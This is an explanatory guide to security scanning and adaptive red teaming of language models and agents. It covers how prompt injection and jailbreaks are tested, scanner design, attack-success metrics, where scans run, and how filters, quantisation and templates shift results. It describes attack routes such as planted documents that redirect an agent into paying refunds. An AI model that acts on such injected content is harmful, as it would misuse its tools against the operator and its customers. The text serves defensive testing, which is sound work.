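# Security scanning and adaptive red teaming of AI models and agents across cloud, on-premises and hybrid deployments

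## What does a security scan of an AI system test?

A security scan of an AI system is an automated test that sends adversarial inputs to a language model, or to a program that relies on one, and checks the responses for behaviour the operator does not want. The term comes from network security, but the attacks differ. A language model takes both instructions and data as text, so an attacker needs skill with ordinary language more than knowledge of protocols or code. Developers also update models already in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so last month's scan may be out of date.

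The *target* of a scan is the model, application or agent being tested, which the scanner calls through an interface. The *backend* is the service or hardware that runs the target's model. For example, a retailer might have a support agent on its website that reads documents such as return policies and suppliers' notices, looks up orders and issues refunds. The retailer runs three versions of the agent. The first uses a managed cloud API, where a provider hosts the model and the retailer sends it requests over the internet. The second uses an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on the retailer's own servers. The third is a hybrid that uses the model on the retailer's servers for conversations about orders and the cloud model for everything else.

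### Model, application and agent

A bare model receives a prompt and returns text. An application adds standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), documents for the model to draw on, and perhaps a filter on inputs or outputs. In an agent, the model also chooses tools to call, reads what they return and decides what to do next. If an attacker gets the retailer's model to approve a refund that nobody is owed, a bare model only returns text approving it, but an agent pays out the money.

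The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, makes a similar distinction. According to the vendor Respan, one OWASP list covers the model as a component of an application, and a separate list covers models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause downstream effects.

In a small experiment, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Mind the Gap*) tested whether findings carry over from one level to another. They attacked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B first on its own and then inside a sales-analysis assistant made up of six cooperating agents. They drew 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. A second model then rewrote each request over four rounds based on the target's replies. A judge model scored the answers, and only the top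 score counted as a success. Attacks on the model alone succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests (39%).

The team next inserted those 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the assistant's run. Each point was one call to the model, with the context accumulated by then. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% across these points. On average, prompts succeeded 57% of the time when inserted as a human message and 40% when inserted as a tool's output. The researchers also took 15 of the 23 goals that attacks on the bare model had failed to achieve and tried them again inside the assistant, for five rounds each. These attacks succeeded an average of 46% of the time at points that involved a tool call and 37% elsewhere.

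Some of this may be luck rather than an effect of the agent. When the team replayed its successful agent-level prompts in the identical context, they were 50 to 80% less effective. On a second run against the bare model, prompts picked because they had worked once would probably also have worked less often, and goals picked because they had failed once would probably have succeeded more often, especially with an extra round. Only such a run could separate the two explanations. Luck is a less likely explanation for the spread from 13% to 87%, since the same 15 prompts were used at every point. Results from one model in one assistant cannot establish a general rate, but they are good reason not to treat a clean scan of a model as a clean scan of the agent, or a bad one as proof that the agent is exposed.

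The application also changes what counts as a failure. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out that testing a bank's chatbot with prompts unrelated to banking can produce a misleading score, and that comparing this score with another application's is even more misleading. When the system is an agent, a scan can record its actions as well as its replies. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues for measuring how far injected content redirects those actions, as well as whether the attack succeeds. If the retailer's agent looks up a stranger's order, fills in the refund and stops at the last step, a scan that checks only for completed payments will record a successful defence.

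### Four kinds of failure

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It is *indirect* when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a document or a tool result. At the retailer, a supplier's notice about a product might contain a line telling the agent to send the supplier a refund the next time a customer asks about that product.

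A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A customer who, using only their own messages, persuades the support agent to explain how to forge a receipt has jailbroken it.

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking as well, and Willison (2024), the developer who coined the term, objected to this. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection requires an application to combine the developer's trusted text and someone else's untrusted text in one string. He named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary form field. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. By these definitions, a model with no developer's instructions cannot be tested for prompt injection unless the tester supplies some instructions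 to override.

Actual tools use these labels more loosely. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which describes the open-source scanner of that name, includes a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks among the scanner's options for testing prompt injection. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that OWASP's 2025 list also groups the two. A retailer that sees a pass mark beside "prompt injection" therefore has to check which prompts the scanner sent. If they were all jailbreaks typed into the chat window, the scan did not test how the system handles the supplier's notice.

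*Toxic output* is abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful language from the target. For example, a support agent might answer a complaint about a late parcel with a slur. This can happen without an attacker, although scanners usually test for it with prompts that make it more likely.

*PII exposure* is the release of personally identifiable information (data that identifies a person, alone or combined with other data) to someone with no right to it. The retailer's agent exposes PII if it gives one customer's delivery address to another. If the address came from an order lookup rather than the model's training data, a scan of the model alone cannot find the leak.

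A *compliance gap* is a difference between what a law, standard or internal policy requires and what the system or its operator does. Suppose the retailer's rules require a person to approve refunds above a certain sum, and the agent pays one without approval. Its reply may still be polite, accurate and free of personal data. A scanner can catch the gap only if somebody has turned the rule into a test. Tools for doing this are appearing, such as asago, which Red Hat Developer describes as an open-source framework that maps governance policies to executable red-team tests. Other gaps, such as the operator's failure to keep a required record, do not appear in the target's answers.

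These classes only partly match the industry's best-known list, from OWASP. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 ranking puts prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, but has no entry named for toxic output or compliance. The ranking also does not follow the number of known attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remain relatively few.

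### The open-source scanners

Security teams were automating this kind of testing before most companies had a chatbot. One tool, PyRIT, grew out of scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote in 2022, when it first attacked generative systems (Help Net Security, *PyRIT*). Microsoft released PyRIT publicly in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), and Lopez Munoz and colleagues (2024) later described it as not tied to any particular model or platform. Another tool, garak, is about as old, with releases going back to at least July 2023 (piwheels, *garak*). Derczynski and colleagues published their paper on it a year later.

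Both projects are still active. The home page of NVIDIA's *garak* calls it "actively updated" by the company and its community, and *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) uses it to scan an in-house chatbot built on an open-weight model. The package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT* offers release 1.2.1, which includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface and can connect to complete applications as well as models. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) compares ten open-source tools by their GitHub records as of 9 November 2026. Promptfoo and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, also had releases in the preceding weeks. Two smaller scanners had gone longer without new code, FuzzyAI since February 2026 and promptmap since December 2025. A tool without recent updates can still run, but its fixed prompts date from its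 last update or earlier.

### From attack to score

garak's design shows the steps of a scan clearly. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back.

The first part is the source of attacks, known as a probe in NVIDIA's *garak*. Each probe tests for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts in a run. Most probes use a *static test suite*, a set of attack prompts fixed before the test and sent whatever the target replies. In *adaptive red teaming*, the attacker, human or automated, uses the target's responses to choose the next attempt. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what a model might receive, so they included a probe in which a second model converses with the target. In late 2024, according to garak's README,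 this probe was still a prototype that ran on a small GPT-2 model and could only try to elicit toxic replies.

The next component is the target, which the scanner reaches through code that accepts and returns text. The target can be any system behind that code, even one without a language model. In the retailer's case, the tester chooses as the target either the cloud provider's model, the open-weight model or the whole support agent, including its order lookup.

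The scanner then records the response. According to garak's *Reporting*, each attempt in garak's log has one of three statuses: not yet sent, answered but not evaluated, or evaluated. This guards against counting an attack that never reached the target as one the target resisted.

A *judge* now decides whether the attack succeeded. It may be a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person. A keyword rule can look for a phrase that shows a jailbreak has worked, and a classifier can estimate whether a reply is toxic. For the retailer's refunds, the best judge might be a check of the payment log. Judges make mistakes, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) stresses that the score depends on the evaluator and is not a fixed property of the model.

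Last, the scanner adds up the verdicts and groups them under the headings of a taxonomy. The choice of taxonomy affects which headings show the most failures. garak also gives each group the lowest grade within it, rather than the average, so that many passes do not hide one serious failure.

### The attack success rate

The usual summary is the *attack success rate*, or ASR, and two different fractions go by that name:

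ASR by attempt = successful attempts ÷ attempts that the judge evaluated

ASR by goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ goals tested

A goal is what the attacker wants, such as a refund on somebody else's order, and an attempt is one try at it. An example in garak's documentation has five prompts with five replies to each. If one of the five replies to each prompt is a breach, the breach rate is 20% by attempt and 100% by goal.

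The success rate by attempt doesn't determine the success rate by goal, or vice versa. Suppose the retailer tests ten goals with ten attempts each and the judge counts ten successes, so the rate by attempt is 10%. If all ten successes belong to one goal, the rate by goal is also 10%, and the retailer has one weakness to fix. If the scan achieves each goal once, the rate by goal is 100%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1% and K = 392, where the chance is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods. One method scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per goal, and the other scored 31% with a single response judged per goal. These scores cannot establish the published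 conclusion that the first method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, with 100 harmful prompts and 49 sampled responses per prompt at each setting. They varied several settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. The added randomness gave many prompts that had almost no chance of success a small chance, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely.

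The treatment of errors also affects the breach rate. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* shows a run of six attacks with three breaches, two blocks and one error, in which the attack never properly tested the agent. The tool excludes the error and reports a breach rate of 60%, whereas dividing by all six attacks would give 50%.

Garak's developers argue that the rate by attempt understates the danger, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. This holds for the retailer's chat window if anyone can freely open new conversations. The argument is weaker if the retailer locks an account after three suspicious requests, because the useful number is then the rate by goal within three tries. A rate by goal is therefore hard to interpret without the *query budget*, the number of calls to the target that the attacker may make for each goal.

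## How can one scanner reach systems on clouds, private servers and hybrids?

The three versions of the retailer's support agent accept requests at different addresses, in different formats and with different credentials. One scanner can test all three if its attacks and judge are separate from the code that calls the target, which is called an *adapter*. The adapter converts each scanner request into one the target accepts, then converts the reply into the scanner's format. To add a backend, a developer writes another adapter without changing the attacks.

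An adapter solves only the format problem. A scanner on the internet still cannot call a model behind the retailer's firewall, so the retailer must also decide where to run the scanner and which data may leave its network.

### How adapters work

garak's name for an adapter is a generator, Promptfoo's is a provider, and PyRIT's is, confusingly, a target. In garak, a generator receives a conversation and returns a list with one entry for each reply requested. An entry is either a message or an empty value, which means that the target failed and could not recover. garak's *Using generators* lists ready-made generators for hosted APIs, for models on the tester's own machine and for ordinary Python functions.

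If garak has no dedicated generator for a web service, the tester can use its general one, which needs settings instead of new code. The tester supplies the service's address, a request template with placeholders for the prompt and API key, and the name of the reply field that holds the text. The retailer would fill in one template for the cloud provider's API and another for the chat service on its website.

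Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a red-teaming service as part of its Prisma AIRS product. Customers can write a Python script to connect the service to any target that the built-in connections don't support. According to the company's *Custom Target Adapters*, the service passes each attack prompt to the script, which calls the target and returns the text of the reply. The company's *Build a Custom Target Adapter* describes one function that builds the request and another that extracts the reply, with optional functions for fetching short-lived access tokens and opening a session on the target's server.

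PyRIT's adapters also record what each target can do. PyRIT's *Prompt Targets* separates chat targets, where the attacker can set the system prompt and edit earlier turns, from targets that only accept a prompt. Several published attack methods often need a chat target, including PAIR and TAP, in which a second model writes and refines the attacks. PyRIT's general adapter for web requests does not handle conversation history, so it cannot support attacks that need to edit earlier turns. When the capability a target lacks is editable history, PyRIT always stops with an error. For other missing capabilities, the tester can configure PyRIT either to stop with an error or to rewrite the conversation into a form the target accepts.

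A scanner that can reach every backend may therefore not be able to run every attack on each one. When testing the retailer's open-weight model directly, a tester can insert invented earlier turns in which the model has already agreed to a forged refund. The website's agent keeps its own history, which a customer can't rewrite, so it is reasonable to leave that attack out of the agent's scan. But the two scans' success rates are then not comparable, because the scans contain different attacks.

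An adapter can also deliver an attack somewhere other than the chat window. PyRIT has one that saves a prompt as a file in Azure's cloud storage, where an application might later read it. The retailer could use it to place a test version of the supplier's notice among the agent's documents. The route matters because defences often cover only some entry points. Cisco's *Secure AI Factory Case Study* (2026) describes a lab where a gateway inspects the user's prompt before the application adds retrieved documents, so a poisoned document reaches the model uninspected. If the tester pasted the supplier's notice into the chat, that gateway might block it, and the scan would pass the system even though the same text could attack it through the document store.

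### Getting a valid reply

A poorly written adapter can turn many ordinary failures between the scanner and the target into good scores. Suppose the retailer's access token expires halfway through a scan, and every later request returns a short error page. Because the page contains nothing harmful, a judge that checks for harmful text passes the second half of the scan, even though none of those attacks reached the agent.

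To prevent this, an adapter has to report what kind of failure occurred. Palo Alto Networks' *Error Signals* describes how the company's service responds to each kind. After an authentication error, the service discards the stored token and retries once. If the target reports too many requests, the service waits a stated number of seconds before retrying. It also retries after a general failure of the target. An adapter that makes its own network calls has to catch network errors itself, because the service reports any uncaught exception as a fault in the adapter rather than the target.

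Rate limits also determine how long a scan takes. If the retailer's own server can spare 30 requests a minute for testing, a suite of 10,000 prompts needs at least five and a half hours. PyRIT lets the tester cap the requests per minute. garak's *Let's build a generator!*, which uses an adapter for the hosting company Replicate as its example, recommends retrying after progressively longer waits, up to 70 seconds, because some runs last for days and a temporary fault shouldn't end them. garak's general web adapter times out after 20 seconds by default, which may be enough for a bare model but not for an agent that looks up an order, reads a policy and calls a payment service before it answers.

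Many services stream a reply in small pieces, which the adapter has to join before passing the reply to the judge. Other applications keep a two-way connection open through the WebSocket protocol. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) lists WebSocket support as a beta feature added in April 2026, with streaming only for formats compatible with OpenAI's.

Sessions are easier to get wrong. The service opens a new WebSocket connection for each attack prompt, according to Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method*. This keeps separate attacks from affecting one another. But if the retailer's agent ties its memory to the connection, an attack spread over five messages would arrive as five unrelated first messages, and the scan would wrongly record that the agent had resisted the full attack. To prevent this, the adapter has to carry a session identifier from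 one connection to the next or resend the earlier turns. Using one session for the whole scan is the opposite mistake, because the agent's replies to the fortieth attack would then depend on the previous 39.

An agent's tool calls may not appear in its text. Many chat APIs return tool calls in a separate field, so an adapter that reads only the text field will get an empty reply when the retailer's model calls a tool to pay a refund. If the scanner calls the finished agent through the website, the response doesn't include that field, because the agent makes the tool call internally and returns only a text message. The tester then needs a second source of evidence, such as the agent's trace of its actions or the payment system's log.

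### Blocked replies

The hardest reply to classify is one that a filter has blocked. Cloud providers often filter a model's input, its output, or both. If an input filter stops a prompt, the model never receives it, so the block isn't evidence that the model would have refused.

Providers signal a block in different ways. Azure OpenAI returns status code 400 when its filter rejects a prompt, according to Microsoft's content filtering documentation. A tester can set garak's web adapter to skip replies with that code, but the adapter would then also skip errors caused by badly formatted requests, which may have the same code. Other services return code 200, which normally means success, and mention the filter only inside the reply. Palo Alto Networks warns that its service has no general way to detect such a block, so it relies on the adapter, whose developer knows the format of the target's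 replies. The service then records the turn as filtered and does not retry.

The application's own code can also remove the provider's filtering notice before it reaches the scanner. Pydantic says that its agent-building library, Pydantic AI, by default raises a filter error only if the filtered reply is empty. If the provider returns a partial answer or a refusal along with the notice, the library passes the text on as ordinary output. If the retailer had built its agent this way, an adapter connected to the agent would receive a normal-looking refusal and could not tell that the filter was involved.

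How to score a block depends on whether the target is the application customers use or the model alone. Suppose the retailer sends 100 attacks to its cloud version. The filter blocks 60, the model refuses 30, and the other 10 succeed. For the application, the attack success rate by attempt is 10%, and the 60 blocks count as defences. For the model, the rate is 25%, because only 40 prompts reached it. If someone later turns off the filter to stop it blocking genuine complaints, the 10% no longer applies, and the 25% covers only the prompts that the filter had let through.

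### Where to run the scanner

An operator can use a vendor's hosted scanner, put a connector inside its private network, or install everything on a network with no outside connection. A relay connector only carries messages between a hosted scanner and the target, while a connector with local processing runs the test on the customer's own machines, so the two differ greatly in what they send out. The table gives the usual arrangement for each.

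| | Hosted scanner | Connector as relay | Connector with local processing | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Vendor's cloud | Vendor's cloud | Customer's network | Customer's network |
| Judge | Vendor's cloud | Vendor's cloud | Customer's network | Customer's network |
| Logs | Vendor's cloud | Mostly vendor's cloud | Customer's network, with some records at the vendor | Customer's network |
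| Crosses the boundary | Attacks, full replies and the target's credentials | Attacks and full replies | Settings, event records and perhaps reports | Updates that staff carry in |

With a hosted scanner, the retailer enters the address of its website's chat service and the credentials of a test account. The vendor's attacker model selects a prompt, the adapter sends it over the internet, and the reply goes back to the vendor's judge and logs. This setup suits the cloud version, whose traffic already leaves the retailer's premises. It also works for a private endpoint if the retailer's firewall allows calls from the vendor's addresses.

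But a test for leaked personal data can itself leak that data. If an attack gets the agent to reveal a customer's home address, the address goes to the scanning vendor and stays in its logs. The retailer can avoid this by filling the test system with invented customer records.

A relay removes the need for an opening in the firewall. Palo Alto Networks' client software for this, called Network Channels, runs inside the customer's own network. Customers can run several copies so that a scan continues if one fails. Each client is another program with access to the private network, so someone has to keep it up to date. Until April 2026, customers had to log in to each machine or read its log files to find out which version it was running, but the service's web interface now lists the versions.

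A relay exposes replies to the vendor. Palo Alto Networks' customers who use a custom adapter keep the code and credentials on their own infrastructure, but the adapter script sends the text of each reply to the service. The retailer could test its in-house agent this way without giving the vendor a password, but any real address in a reply would reach the vendor.

### Cisco's hybrid design

Cisco AI Defense, a commercial product that combines red teaming with filters for live traffic, uses local processing. In its *AI Defense on Cisco AI PODs Reference Architecture*, Cisco (2026) divides the product into a control plane, which Cisco hosts and where the customer configures tests, and a data plane on the customer's servers, which does the testing and filtering. For the retailer's in-house model, a scan would go as follows:

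1. An engineer installs the connector on the retailer's servers. It opens an encrypted connection to Cisco through port 443, the port for ordinary secure web traffic.
2. In Cisco's web console, the engineer enters the model's internal address, a template for requests and the location of the text in its replies.
3. The settings travel to the connector over the open connection.
4. Software on the retailer's servers sends the attacks to the model and processes the replies.
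5. The engineer follows the test's progress in the console.

Cisco's side never opens a connection, so the model needs no public address. But once the connection is open, data can flow both ways, and an outbound-only firewall rule does not limit what data leaves the network.

According to the *AI Defense Data Sheet* from Cisco (2026), data from applications, models and agents stays in the customer's environment, and only the metadata needed for management goes to Cisco. In the case study, Cisco built the system on two clusters of servers in an Atlanta lab and found that the local software could inspect prompts and block an injection attempt. These tests establish that inspection works on site, but not that sensitive data stays there. The lab did not independently capture the outgoing traffic to check it for prompts or replies, and the firewall at the edge of the network was in the rack but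 not configured.

Cisco places the red-teaming reports in the hosted control plane, and a useful report quotes the replies that failed. The retailer should find out whether these quotations leave its network before it tests with real orders. Data can also leave through monitoring software. The Atlanta lab kept its logs on site but sent performance metrics and traces to a cloud service. A retailer with the same setup that adds prompts to its traces would send those too.

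Local processing limited the lab's testing. A red-team scan of single prompts passed, which means only that it ran to completion and produced a report, not that it measured how many weaknesses the scan could find. The lab could not run the adaptive test, which holds a conversation over several turns, because the hybrid connector did not support it. Cisco acknowledges that the lab therefore did not test for conversational jailbreaks, which it calls a common attack pattern.

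The case study is dated 31 August 2026, and support may vary between product versions. In an undated announcement of a partnership with Armada, Cisco advertises adaptive red teaming of models that business customers run on shared GPU clusters. GPU operators offer these clusters as a managed service through Armada's Bridge platform. Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide*, updated in November 2026, has a page on interpreting adaptive results and a separate set-up for testing agents on Amazon's cloud. A buyer should ask Cisco to run an adaptive test on the exact type of deployment the buyer plans to use, because the product's name doesn't show whether that deployment is supported.

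Local processing also needs hardware. The smallest configuration in Cisco's reference architecture has two servers with four GPUs each, and the largest has three servers with eight each, plus three machines to manage the cluster. These servers filter live traffic as well as scan, and they are in addition to the GPUs that run the retailer's model. The Atlanta lab gave AI Defense its own cluster so that it wouldn't compete with models for GPUs.

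### The retailer's hybrid agent

Cisco's *AI Security Everywhere* advertises the same hybrid software for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and for customers' own data centres. The retailer's hybrid agent sends everything except conversations about orders to the cloud model. A connector inside the retailer's network could send attacks to the complete agent, and the scanner's data would stay on site. But whenever the agent used the cloud model, it would send the attack and perhaps the earlier conversation to the cloud provider, as it does with a customer's message.

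The hand-over between the two models is worth testing separately. A customer might ask about an order, receive a delivery address in the reply, and then ask about opening hours. If the agent forwards the whole conversation to the cloud model with the second question, the cloud provider receives the address. Scanning each model on its own would miss this, because the fault is in the code that chooses between them.

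The retailer can use different arrangements for different systems. F5's *Securing Private AI*, a vendor's blog post, suggests hosted red teaming for some uses and a local or private-cloud installation for models trained on sensitive data. By that reasoning, the retailer could test its public product assistant with a hosted scanner and keep tests of the order system within its own environment.

### Working without a connection

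The data plane in Cisco's hybrid product needs outbound access to Cisco for its settings, installation files and updates. On a network with no outside connection, the retailer has to bring in every component itself.

Open-source scanners can test an in-house agent on a network with no internet access. Staff would download the scanner, its attack prompts and the weights of an attacker model and a judge model on a connected machine, check the files, and copy them to the isolated network. The scanner then attacks the agent, and the judge and logs stay on the same network. garak can run models locally, and Aracan's guide to it is for teams that want to start with hardware they already own. PyRIT can load a model from a local folder. The models that rewrite its attacks and score the replies use the same kind of adapter as the system under test, so they can be local too. PyRIT's local adapter tries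 to download any missing model files, which will fail on the isolated network.

In return, the retailer is limited to an attacker and judge that fit on its own GPUs, while a hosted vendor can use larger models. A weaker attacker will probably find fewer working attacks, which makes the target look safer. A weaker judge can miss harmful replies or count harmless ones as harmful. The attack library is also only as recent as the last delivery, so a scan in June with prompts from January omits everything that attackers learned in between. The retailer can't tell from the final score whether a change reflects these effects or a real improvement in the agent.

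One remedy is to test a copy of the agent outside the closed network. An open-weight model has the same weights wherever it runs, so the retailer can build the copy with the same instructions and tools but invented customers, and attack it with a stronger hosted scanner. Staff can then try the successful attacks on the real installation. This lets the retailer check whether its local scanner is missing attacks that a better one would find. The copy won't match the original in every detail, and the next section discusses how much such differences matter.

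A disconnected test also cannot cover the whole hybrid agent. Without a route to the cloud model, the retailer can test only the conversations about orders, and has to test the choice between the models somewhere else.

### Containing a test of an agent

If the scanner gets the retailer's live agent to pay 200 refunds during a test, the retailer loses that money. The tester therefore has to set up an environment where the agent can carry out the harmful action without causing real harm.

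The test system should first be filled with invented customers, orders, addresses and payment cards, and the agent's credentials should work only there. The refund tool can connect to a payment company's test service, which records a refund without moving money. Every email the agent tries to send should go to a test mailbox, so that no real supplier or customer receives it.

Spending limits protect against mistakes in that set-up. The payment system should enforce a cap on the total refunds in a test, because an attack may well persuade the agent to ignore a cap written in its instructions. The retailer also needs a limit on calls to the model, since an adaptive attacker and an agent that answers each message with ten tool calls can run up a large bill overnight.

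Network isolation guards against connections nobody anticipated. The safest rule denies every outgoing connection except those on a short list, and the tester should confirm before the scan that a forbidden connection fails. The design of Cisco's Atlanta lab specified such a rule for every group of AI programs, but Cisco reports that it had not yet run the tests in which a program attempts a forbidden connection.

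In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed misconfigured evaluations in which models under test reached real organisations. Those evaluations tested how well a model can attack computer systems, unlike routine scans of a company's chatbot. A scan of the retailer's agent is much less likely to break into anything, but its safety also depends on the test environment having no working route to anyone else's systems.

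The retailer's security staff need to recognise the test as well. Palo Alto Networks' service adds a header with a random identifier to every request it sends, so staff can find the scan's traffic in their logs and filter out the alerts it causes. The filter should match only identifiers from scans the retailer has scheduled. Otherwise, an attacker could go unnoticed by adding such a header to their own requests.

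After the scan, the retailer should restore the order database from a copy made beforehand, cancel the test credentials, and clear everything the agent has stored, including its memory and any queued emails or refunds. It should also remove the planted documents, which are the easiest to forget. If the test version of the supplier's notice stays in a document store that the live agent also reads, the next real customer to ask about that product could set off the attack.

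## Does the same test mean the same thing on every backend?

One adapter interface lets the retailer send identical attacks to every backend, but the systems that answer them may still differ. Suppose the retailer rents its open-weight model from a hosting company as a standby for its own servers. It sends the same 100 attacks to both, and 12 succeed on its own servers and 20 at the host. Although both backends list the model under the same name, the host may filter requests, add instructions, format conversations differently, compress the weights, use different sampling settings or even serve a different model. The gap may also be due to chance.

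### Filters

To measure a filter's effect, a tester has to keep the model behind it fixed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this by running open-weight models themselves, so no provider's filter could interfere. In one test, they sent 100 harmful requests to Pixtral-12B as text inside an image. Without a filter, 60% succeeded. A filter that can read images cut this to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61% because the requests never reached them.

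In another test, the text of the requests was disguised. One filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44. If the retailer moved from a host with such a filter to one without, it would lose those blocks, but the model would probably refuse some of the same requests.

Tests that compare the same model with and without a cloud provider's own filter are harder to find. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team, instead compares the built-in filters of three cloud platforms, counting the harmful prompts they let through and the harmless ones they block. Settings also vary within a platform. Microsoft lets customers set the filter strictness separately for prompts and replies, so two customers with the same model can get different scores.

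### Hidden instructions and chat templates

A hosted service may put its own instructions ahead of the customer's. The customer can't remove them, so they can't run the test with and without them. Researchers can add instructions to a model they run themselves, but this only shows the effect such instructions could have, not the effect of a particular host's instructions.

Chat templates are easier to study. A template turns a conversation into the single string that the model reads, with markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. It can also add text, such as the date in Llama 3.2's template. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to keep that date constant so that runs on different days would be comparable.

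*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) mainly covers how templates affect training, but it also reports tests of three small models as released. Without the proper template, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12% to 35% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 12% to 18% for Gemma-2-2B and from 18% to 34% for Qwen2.5-3B. A partly wrong template can be worse than none. Qwen's rate reached 49% with only the markers that identify the speaker removed, compared with 32% with every marker removed.

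An adapter that bypasses the template and sends raw text to a model could therefore make the model look much less safe than it is in use. Two copies of a model with identical weights can also have different templates. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the GGUF file format stores the template in the same file as the weights, and the software that runs the model loads the template automatically. Anyone with the file can change the template with ordinary editing tools.

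### Quantisation

*Quantisation* means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose. The retailer's host could easily have approved that copy if it checked only the quality of its answers.

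Kaya found smaller changes, in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant at 4 bits in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The judge found that the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. Kaya also labelled replies without knowing which copy had written them, and found an increase of 19 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33.

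Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. They shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real rounding error, the change in behaviour reversed too. The effect therefore comes from the particular rounding, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, barely changed either model's behaviour.

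This may help explain why the two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that two 4-bit copies refused direct harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often, whereas Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The copies were made with different rounding methods and tested with different prompts, either of which could account for the difference. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods, so results from small models may overstate the risk for a large cloud model.

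Quantisation can also break a model outright. Kaya excluded a quantised copy of Qwen2.5-3B for this reason. A judge that looks only for harmful text would pass both gibberish and error pages, so a scan should first check that each backend can answer harmless questions.

### Sampling and batching

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting values for the random choice of words) at each temperature. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") across the 20 runs. At temperature 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13 to 24% of prompts.

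Many such changes cancel out in the total, as they mostly did in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, but the total can still change for some models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models and had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels. If the retailer scans at a high level and then runs the agent at a low one to save money, the scan will probably overstate how well the deployed agent resists jailbreaks.

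A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. This happens because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, causing tiny rounding differences. If two words are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word.

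*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that batching rarely affects refusals. A manual check of 63 apparent changes confirmed 17, giving an estimated rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automated scoring gave rates from 0 to 2.39%. Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed, including some ordinary knowledge questions. On the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, 22 labels changed again, but none did with a vLLM setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size.

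Larsen's figure at temperature 0 is higher, at 5 to 12% of prompts, but some of that comes from the judge's inconsistency. Batching alone is therefore unlikely to explain the retailer's 8-point gap.

### Unannounced updates

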